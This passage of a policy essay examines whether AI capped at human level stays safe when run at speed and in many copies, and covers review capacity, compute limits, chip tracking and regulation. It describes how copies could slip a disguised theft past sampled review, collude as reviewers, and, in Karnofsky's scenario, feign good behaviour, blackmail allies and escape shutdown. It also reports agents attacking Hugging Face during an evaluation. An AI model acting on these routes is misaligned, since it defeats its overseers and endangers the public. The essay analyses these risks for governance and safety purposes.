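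Arbel and his colleagues, all legal scholars or philosophers, think that finding the responsible human won't always be enough, since agents will sometimes do harm without asking or telling anyone. The law would then have to deter the agents themselves, which it can't do unless it can tell them apart. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that punishing a whole model also punishes copies that did nothing wrong, but if a court punishes one agent's account, a user can open another and commit the same crime again.

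### Ten thousand hours of work an hour

A thousand copies running at ten times human speed produce 10,000 person-hours of work every hour. If a reviewer needs one minute to check each person-hour, 167 people have to be reviewing at all times. Because the copies never stop, the owner needs about 730 full-time reviewers to cover all the shifts.

| Time to check an hour of work | Reviewers on duty at every moment | Full-time reviewers needed |
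|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 167 | 730 |
| 6 minutes | 1,000 | 4,400 |
| 1 hour | 10,000 | 44,000 |

The copies do as much work as 44,000 full-time employees, so a company could afford 730 reviewers and perhaps even 4,400. Delays in review are harder to deal with. If the reviewers work only from nine to five, the copies do 160,000 hours of work before the reviewers return the next morning. That is 80 years of full-time work for one person, and much of it may depend on a mistake that a copy made soon after five.

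An owner could save money by checking only a sample. Ten reviewers on duty can check 6 percent of the work if they spend a minute on each hour of it. Suppose some of the copies prepare a theft that takes 50 hours of work, and a reviewer would recognise any of those hours as suspicious. Reviewers sampling at random would have a 95 percent chance of catching it. But 50 copies could finish the job in six minutes, so the money might be gone before anyone looked. If the copies disguised the theft so well that a reviewer would recognise only one of the 50 hours as suspicious, the chance of catching it would fall to about 6 percent.

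The record of reasoning that Leahy wanted would make each check easier, because a person could follow every step. But he admitted that following the whole chain behind a product like his computer would take a massive amount of work, which nobody would want to do every time.

Employers have a milder version of this problem with people. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) notes that monitoring gets more expensive as people delegate more complex work, particularly work they couldn't do themselves. The law partly makes up for this by requiring human agents, such as lawyers, to tell their clients anything important, including their own breaches of duty. That rule is hard to apply to AI because working out what an AI system "knows" is still an open scientific problem. A reliable record of the system's reasoning would largely solve this problem, which is an advantage of Conjecture's design over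 ordinary AI.

Copies could also check each other's work at full speed, as they did with mixed success in the translation of Bun. But if the copies shared the aim of carrying out the theft, a reviewer with the same aim would have a reason to approve it, which would be worse than a shared blind spot.

### A thousand von Neumanns

The AI in Leahy's own example exceeds a human-level cap only in speed and breadth of reading. He asked Greenberg to imagine a system as smart as von Neumann that never sleeps, has no mercy, has read every book and reasons ten times as fast as a person. Someone runs 1,000 copies and tells them to make as much money as possible. Leahy thought they might hack the stock market, blackmail competitors or hire hitmen. He said a thousand such "sociopaths" could probably destroy the world, or at least start a third world war.

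Greenberg objected that there was a big gap between making money and ending the world, then described how it might be crossed in stages. He suggested that a thousand von Neumanns could plausibly make a billion dollars, use the money to run 100,000 copies, and have those copies build an army of drones. Neither estimated how likely any stage was. If each of the three had a 50 percent chance given the one before, the whole sequence would have about a 12 percent chance, which is much less than "probably" but still far too high a risk for a product.

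The example depends on ruthlessness as well as numbers. Leahy said most people put limited effort into a goal and then settle for what they have. He expected AI systems to be more like speedrunners, who spend years finding ways to finish a video game a few seconds sooner. Laws rarely have to deal with people who pursue money that relentlessly, and 1,000 of them working together would be very unusual.

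Karnofsky made the argument about numbers on a much larger scale, writing on his blog, Cold Takes, that several hundred million AI copies would outnumber the US armed forces, including reserves, by more than a hundred to one. He thought the copies could earn money online, recruit or blackmail human allies, and get those allies to rent servers where nobody could shut the AIs down. The AIs could behave well until they had enough support to win, as rebels often do before a civil war. Wiblin and Harris (2023), in *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*, quote him as saying that the entire case for extreme concern about AI holds even if no AI is ever smarter than the most capable people.

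In the blog post, Karnofsky assumes that the copies want to overthrow humanity and will work together to do it, and says he will give his reasons in later posts. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario* also objects, tentatively, that he leaves out the likely geopolitical situation. Governments that expected AI to decide their security might intervene before one company's AI workforce grew to hundreds of millions. His argument is therefore better evidence about the capabilities of human-level copies than about their likely behaviour. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. The attack shows that many agents can act together in ways their developer did not intend, although nobody had capped those agents at human level.

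### Millions of copies, very few minds

Even copies that never rebel could concentrate power. In September 2025 Kokotajlo told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he expects between one and five companies to dominate AI, each running up to three of its smartest systems in about a million copies. The values of around ten minds would then decide almost everything. Nobody can reliably choose those values at present, and if that changes, he fears that a few chief executives will choose them.

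Kokotajlo added the condition "if they're superintelligent", so his forecast doesn't apply directly to capped systems. But part of his reasoning doesn't depend on superintelligence. He pointed out that even dictators have always needed people to fill the army and run the factories. Copies of a human-level AI with suitable machines could do both jobs, and they might never refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

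His remedy is to let everyone vote on AI systems' values. He considers this more realistic than spreading AI development across millions of small projects, because large data centres are much more efficient. Developers of capped systems could also copy a more varied set of people, though this would mean including some who are less able. Neither remedy would help much if developers could not reliably give a system the values people had chosen.

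### Can institutions adapt?

Defenders of a cap can point out that governments already control very large groups of people. Walmart has about two million employees, and the largest armies are about as large. Most of these organisations obey the law most of the time, although none of their managers could read everything their staff write.

However, large organisations are governable partly because their members differ. Employees resign, talk to journalists and refuse orders, and copies of an AI with the same aims might do none of these things. Organisations also grow slowly enough for regulators to notice, whereas a workforce of AI copies can double in an afternoon. Wei Dai complains that people don't know how to make even today's companies behave, and a company with such a workforce would be harder to control.

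Institutions have adapted to new kinds of participants before. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) notes that legal identity is an invention that developed as trade and cities grew and people could no longer rely on knowing everyone they dealt with. AI agents do not yet have an equivalent. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) proposes that agents register before they can make contracts, so that authorities can punish an agent by cancelling its registration. Medieval courts similarly declared people outlaws and withdrew the law's protection from them. The proposal leaves open whether the operator of a banned agent may register a new one.

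Arbel and colleagues propose a kind of company called an A-corp, which people would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, sign contracts, sue and be sued, and each of its actions would need a digital certificate traceable to its owners. The AI systems would need the company's money and computing power to pursue their goals, so they would have reason to avoid fines and to share control only with agents that had the same goals. A-corps that chose badly would tend to go bankrupt.

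This would give courts something to punish, but the surviving A-corps would be groups of AI systems with common goals and their own resources, much like what Karnofsky fears. The idea is also untested, and Arbel and colleagues doubt that companies would adopt it widely unless the law required them to.

Lawmakers would also have to decide the legal status of a copy. Gurney (2026), in *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, simulated a market in which 16 providers competed to plan routes for customers, and then copied each provider's skill. In one version, every copy became a new business. In another, the original owner kept the rights to the copy's work, and in a third, the copy inherited the original's obligations but not its money. The copies did the same work in each version, but different parties owed that work and received payment for it. Every task succeeded, so the simulation gives no evidence about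 what happens when a copy breaks a promise.

### Aims and autonomy

A thousand copies that stop after each task and wait for a person are much less dangerous than a thousand that pursue a goal for months. Leahy's von Neumanns are frightening because somebody told them to maximise money and left them unsupervised. A CoEm used as he intended would have no goals of its own, but he acknowledged that a user could easily remove that restriction.

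Karnofsky described a good outcome in the interview that Wiblin and Harris published. He said that law-abiding people mostly keep the many malicious people in check by outnumbering them, and that safe AI systems could do the same to dangerous ones. The safe systems could also shut down any system whose developer refused to let others test it.

A cap makes this more plausible, because when no system can out-think the rest, the larger side usually has the advantage. But if most of the safe systems were copies of one original, a single flaw could make the majority dangerous. Outnumbering even one uncapped system might also be little help against it.

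## Can limits on speed, copies and rival systems preserve both safety and usefulness?

If speed, number of copies, autonomy and pooled learning can make a human-level system dangerous, its developer could limit those too. The developer could run copies no faster than people think, and only as many as its staff can supervise. Each copy could stop after every task, and copies could share only notes that a person has read. With all these limits, the system would be much more like the ordinary staff that laws and institutions already cope with, but it would also lose most of the advantages that were supposed to make it worth building.

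### How much work can people review?

The strictest limit on autonomy is a rule that a person must approve every output before anyone uses it. Suppose a city planning officer takes ten hours to assess a building application, but only one hour to check an assessment by a capped AI. She can then deal with ten times as many applications. If review takes a share *r* of the time the work would take, output per person can rise by a factor of at most

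1/*r*

Some assessments will be wrong. If the officer has to redo a share *q* of them herself, the gain falls to

1 / (*r* + *q*)

| Review time, as a share of the time the work would take | Gain if nothing needs redoing | Gain if she redoes 1 in 20 | Gain if she redoes 1 in 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sixtieth | 60 times | 15 times | 4.6 times |
| One tenth | 10 times | 6.7 times | 3.3 times |
| One quarter | 4 times | 3.3 times | 2.2 times |
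| One half | 2 times | 1.8 times | 1.4 times |

Quick review is of little use if the AI is unreliable. The AI could redo the work it got wrong, and the officer would only have to review it a second time, but the AI might repeat the mistake.

This rule makes separate limits on speed and copies almost unnecessary. An officer who works 2,000 hours a year can check 20,000 hours' worth of assessments, which two or three copies running day and night at human speed would produce in a year. A single copy at ten times human speed would keep more than four officers busy, and any further copies would only add to the assessments waiting for review. Limits on speed and copies would still be a useful precaution in case a company stopped reviewing.

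Reviewers also have to catch most of the mistakes. Suppose one assessment in twenty contains a serious mistake, whether a person or an AI writes it. An officer who assessed 200 applications a year without AI made ten serious mistakes. With AI, she would receive 2,000 assessments a year containing 100 serious mistakes, and she would have to catch 90 of them to keep the total at ten.

A tenfold gain in output would be enormous for a business, but its strategic effect would be smaller. Suppose 1,000 safety researchers spend all their time reviewing AI work equivalent to that of 10,000 researchers. If research speed grows with the square root of the number of researchers working in parallel (λ = 0.5), their research goes about three times as fast. If experiments kept pace, a developer with a one-year lead could then do roughly three years' worth of safety research before its rivals caught up.

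That could matter a great deal, but for the most important research, review may take far more than a tenth of the time. Bowkis and colleagues doubted that anyone could reliably test the overall judgement that a new system is safe. Properly checking the argument for that judgement might take as long as writing it, which would eliminate the gain.

### Reviewing the procedure instead of the output

Conjecture's later design partly avoids this problem. A person would work with a "meta-system" that could build a module for any human-level task, and users could read and edit each module's steps. Conjecture wanted to use language models sparingly and to avoid training one network to do a whole job, because nobody would understand the process that gave such a network its goals. It promised that users could intervene, which is less demanding than requiring them to approve every output.

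Suppose the planning officer spends 40 hours checking a module for garage applications, and the module then handles 5,000 of them. Review now takes about half a minute per application instead of an hour. This works because most garages are alike, though the module might wrongly approve one above a gas main if nobody had thought to mention that risk. Research is much less repetitive, so Conjecture's design would help most with routine work and least with the safety research that Conjecture originally hoped to speed up.

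### Why a cap needs limits on rivals

A company that accepts these limits will still struggle against rivals that don't. On one reading, cognitive emulation was never meant to win an unregulated race. Most AI safety proposals try to burden developers only slightly, because companies in a race would ignore more demanding ones. Conjecture instead accepted slower development and weaker systems, which makes sense if governments already control how anyone may build advanced AI. Leahy and Alfour came close to assuming such control in their roadmap.

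The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, has proposed such controls. "How to not build AGI", a chapter of his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, argues for hard limits on computing power because governments can count it much more easily than they can judge what software can do. He wants China and the United States to decide independently not to build superintelligence and then negotiate an agreement that others can join.

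*A Narrow Path*, a plan from ControlAI, where Leahy now works, aims first to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. International institutions would then make the restrictions stable, and people would develop transformative AI under human control only after that. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, said on the Future of Life Institute Podcast (*Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*) that planners who set a definite number have to ask whether their measures would hold for that long. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a later ControlAI brief, sets out specific rules for national regulators.

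| | Keep the Future Human | ControlAI |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Reports above 10²⁵ calculations, a ban above 10²⁷ | A licence above 10²⁵ calculations |
| Running | Reports above 10¹⁸ calculations a second, a ban above 10²⁰ | A licence for data centres above 10¹⁷ calculations a second |
| Ability | Strict liability for systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous | A ban on systems that surpass human intelligence in general tasks, escape their environment or improve other AIs |
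| Main checks | Signals from the chips, and permissions that expire | Hardware tracking, checks on customers and safety cases |

A safety case is a structured argument that a system won't do what its developer fears. ControlAI proposes to ban any system without one and to let a regulator delete a developer's AI systems or prosecute the developer.

A human-level cap doesn't stop a workforce of capped AIs from making its own software more efficient. The ban on AIs that improve other AIs would close that gap, but it could also catch Conjecture's meta-system, whose purpose is to build new modules. If regulators read the ban strictly, it would change nearly everyone's job at AI companies, where programmers now use AI for most of their code, but a loose reading would let companies automate their research gradually.

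### What the computing limits would allow

Aguirre chose his limit on computing speed to prevent runaway superintelligence, and it is far too high to keep a human-level system to a human scale. If a human-level mind needs 10¹⁵ calculations a second, as Erdil and Besiroglu assumed, one system at the limit could do the thinking of 100,000 people. Leahy's thousand ordinary intelligences would need 10¹⁸ calculations a second, the level at which Aguirre would start requiring reports. ControlAI's licence would apply to a data centre running about 100 human-level minds.

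Aguirre's method of counting computation could limit how much copies of an AI learn from one another. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* counts every computation that could have changed an AI output, including the training of the model and the computation behind any earlier AI output it used. If 10,000 copies read one another's notes and ran nonstop at 10¹⁵ calculations a second, they would reach the 10²⁷ limit in about three years. Copies that never exchanged anything would be counted separately.

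The count stops wherever a person has made "a significant change" to the input. This would give developers a reason to put people between the copies, but also to pass off trivial edits as significant. A reviewer who read every note and approved them all unchanged might not stop the count, even though she had done what a careful employer would want.

Both proposals would also restrict some human-bounded systems. *Keep the Future Human* classifies a system's intelligence as strong if it matches human experts at its best tasks. If the system is also general and autonomous, its developer would need approval before training it, and could release it only with a guarantee that the risk stays within authorised limits. If a person directed its work, the rules would be lighter, but the developer would still have to register it and submit to independent audits. A system below expert level at its intended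 tasks could escape strict liability. Capping a system at the level of a competent professional would therefore have a legal advantage over capping it at von Neumann's level.

ControlAI's position is harder to reconcile with a general human-level worker. Its brief would ban systems that surpass human intelligence, but in its *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025), ControlAI also told the US government that AI able to do any intellectual task a human can would itself be a severe danger, and recommended narrower tools instead. A composite expert would therefore be unacceptable to ControlAI even if it never outperformed the best living person at any task.

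### How inspectors would check

Computing power is relatively easy to inspect because few companies supply the equipment. Keep the Future Human notes that only ASML makes the machines that etch advanced AI chips, and that TSMC manufactures the vast majority of the chips. It proposes that these companies and their customers build controls into the hardware.

Each chip could hold a secret key and use it to sign messages. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a chip's signed reply reaches a monitoring station within a millisecond of the question, the chip must be less than 150 kilometres away. Chips could also be built to connect only to chips on an approved list, which would limit the size of a cluster. They could need a new permission after a set number of calculations, so that a regulator could switch a model off by withholding permission.

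Aguirre also suggests a speed limit on running models. If the limit applies to calculations per second, developers could get around it by making models more efficient. A model that needed half as much computing per word could write twice as fast within the limit, so regulators who wanted to keep it at human speed would also have to measure its output.

He would begin with an American request to halt any training run above the limit, then register large runs and chips in the United States. An international agency would follow, and chips would eventually report directly to it. Countries that joined would refuse to export advanced chips to those that didn't. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a similar plan for a coalition led by the United States and China. The plan relies on chip tracking because the two sides don't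 trust each other, and it would also ban some research. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* likewise describes the chip supply chain as a major source of leverage, but its outlook is fairly pessimistic even for regulation within one country.

The controls work best on new chips from cooperating suppliers and would be much less effective on chips already hidden. The hardware also cannot stop a powerful government from leaving the agreement. If one left, its rivals would have to decide whether to enforce the limit or abandon it.

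### When better software weakens the cap

A fixed limit on computing power doesn't cap what AI systems can do, because developers keep finding ways to do more with the same chips. Aguirre acknowledges this in Keep the Future Human, citing a trend in which the computation needed for a given level of image-recognition performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. He says that if the most capable systems followed the same trend, the limit would not be useful for very long.

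At Aguirre's running limit of 10²⁰ calculations a second, a data centre would need nearly four months to reach his training limit of 10²⁷, which gives inspectors some time to notice. If software kept improving 2.5-fold a year, after five years the same data centre could train an equally capable model in little more than a day. To keep permitted models from becoming more capable, the international agency would have to cut the training limit about 100-fold in that time. The limit would then cover many more organisations, making the plan less practical than it is today, when only a small number of companies are involved.

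The limit might already be too high. Greenblatt thought a training run of 10²⁷ calculations would produce a vastly superhuman system if machines learned as efficiently as brains. Nobody knows how to train a machine that efficiently, but a rule meant to last 20 years has to allow for someone working it out. A ban on research into better methods would help, although a few researchers with a new idea are much harder to detect than 100,000 chips.

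Developers can also add ability after training. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws on advanced AI mostly assume that larger training runs produce better systems, just as companies were turning to models that reason for longer during use. A rule that counts only training would miss ability added later. Aguirre's limits partly deal with this, since they cover running models as well as training them.

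### Measuring ability directly

Miotti accepts that computing power is only a proxy for intelligence. He told the Future of Life Institute Podcast that researchers cannot measure intelligence, just as scientists once could not measure temperature. Developers can predict that a larger training run will produce a better model, but not at what point a model will program or persuade as well as a person. ControlAI therefore combines limits on computing power with bans on certain abilities, and hopes that a science of intelligence will eventually provide a better measure.

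Regulators can't enforce a ban on abilities until they can measure them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) criticised a proposed American framework for relying on measurements that do not exist. It found no agreed way to evaluate recursive self-improvement, loss of control or even the ability to help with cyberattacks. Under the framework, a government body would develop the methods later, together with the companies it would be measuring.

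ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* would require companies to demonstrate that an AI won't use forbidden abilities before they run it. This puts the burden of proof on developers, including those building human-bounded AI. A developer who couldn't show that a system stays below its ceiling couldn't run it, even if she had sincerely tried to cap it. Conjecture's readable modules might make compliance easier to demonstrate if their records were reliable.

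### Slowing development is different from capping it

Much of the debate in 2026 was about pace. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposed thresholds for automated AI research that is likely to create severe risks. The policy would leave a company's AI research alone until it crossed a threshold. Incentives would then encourage it to move computing power and staff from that research to new applications, or to making further automation safer.

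Slowing development delays a dangerous system, whereas capping ability prevents it for as long as the cap lasts. If a company is two years from building such a system, halving its pace stretches that to four. In the two extra years, reviewed copies of a capped AI working at three times the usual pace could do about six years' worth of safety research. But the company would still build the dangerous system at the end unless somebody decided otherwise.

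In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei called for external evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. The Indian news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, and that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. The Associated Press reported later that month that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models until it had better safeguards.

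Governments have done less. According to NDTV Profit, Donald Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors at the end of September, but it is voluntary and can't be enforced in court. Axios reported that the United States and China had agreed to a dialogue on AI and a channel for discussing incidents. None of these steps limits how capable AI can become. They haven't clearly slowed progress either, since Anthropic told investors in November that it had met its threshold for doubled progress. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* would prohibit the development of superintelligence in Britain, but it is a campaign group's draft, not law.

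### Would a successful ban make capped systems unnecessary?

If governments did stop uncapped AI, capped systems would have much less to do. Human researchers would have decades for safety research, so nobody would need thousands of AI copies to finish it before a rival's launch. There would also be less reason to accept the risks of running AI at high speed and in large numbers. An effective ban would therefore make capped AI safer to use, but it would also remove the emergency that gave it strategic value.

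Supporters can reply that people may not accept a 20-year ban if they believe it is depriving them of cures and higher incomes, and that capped systems could make it easier to accept by supplying many of those benefits. Miotti expects AI to automate the vast majority of labour even without superintelligence. In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre predicts that "Tool AI" would still be an enormous industry under his limits. The growth models partly support this reply, since none of them requires AI to do anything that people can't.

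The reply is strongest for ordinary voters and customers, who mostly want cheaper services and better medicine. It is weaker for a government that wants uncapped AI for its army, because those benefits wouldn't make up for losing a war. Existing AI systems could also provide many of the same benefits, so supporters of a ban might not need anything like cognitive emulation.

A large capped industry would also make the ban easier to break. It would keep huge data centres running, train thousands of engineers, and pay for the efficiency research that weakens limits on computing power. Civilian nuclear programmes pose a similar problem, because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. Inspectors would have to watch the industry closely for as long as the ban lasted, and each improvement in software would give them less time to detect a violation.
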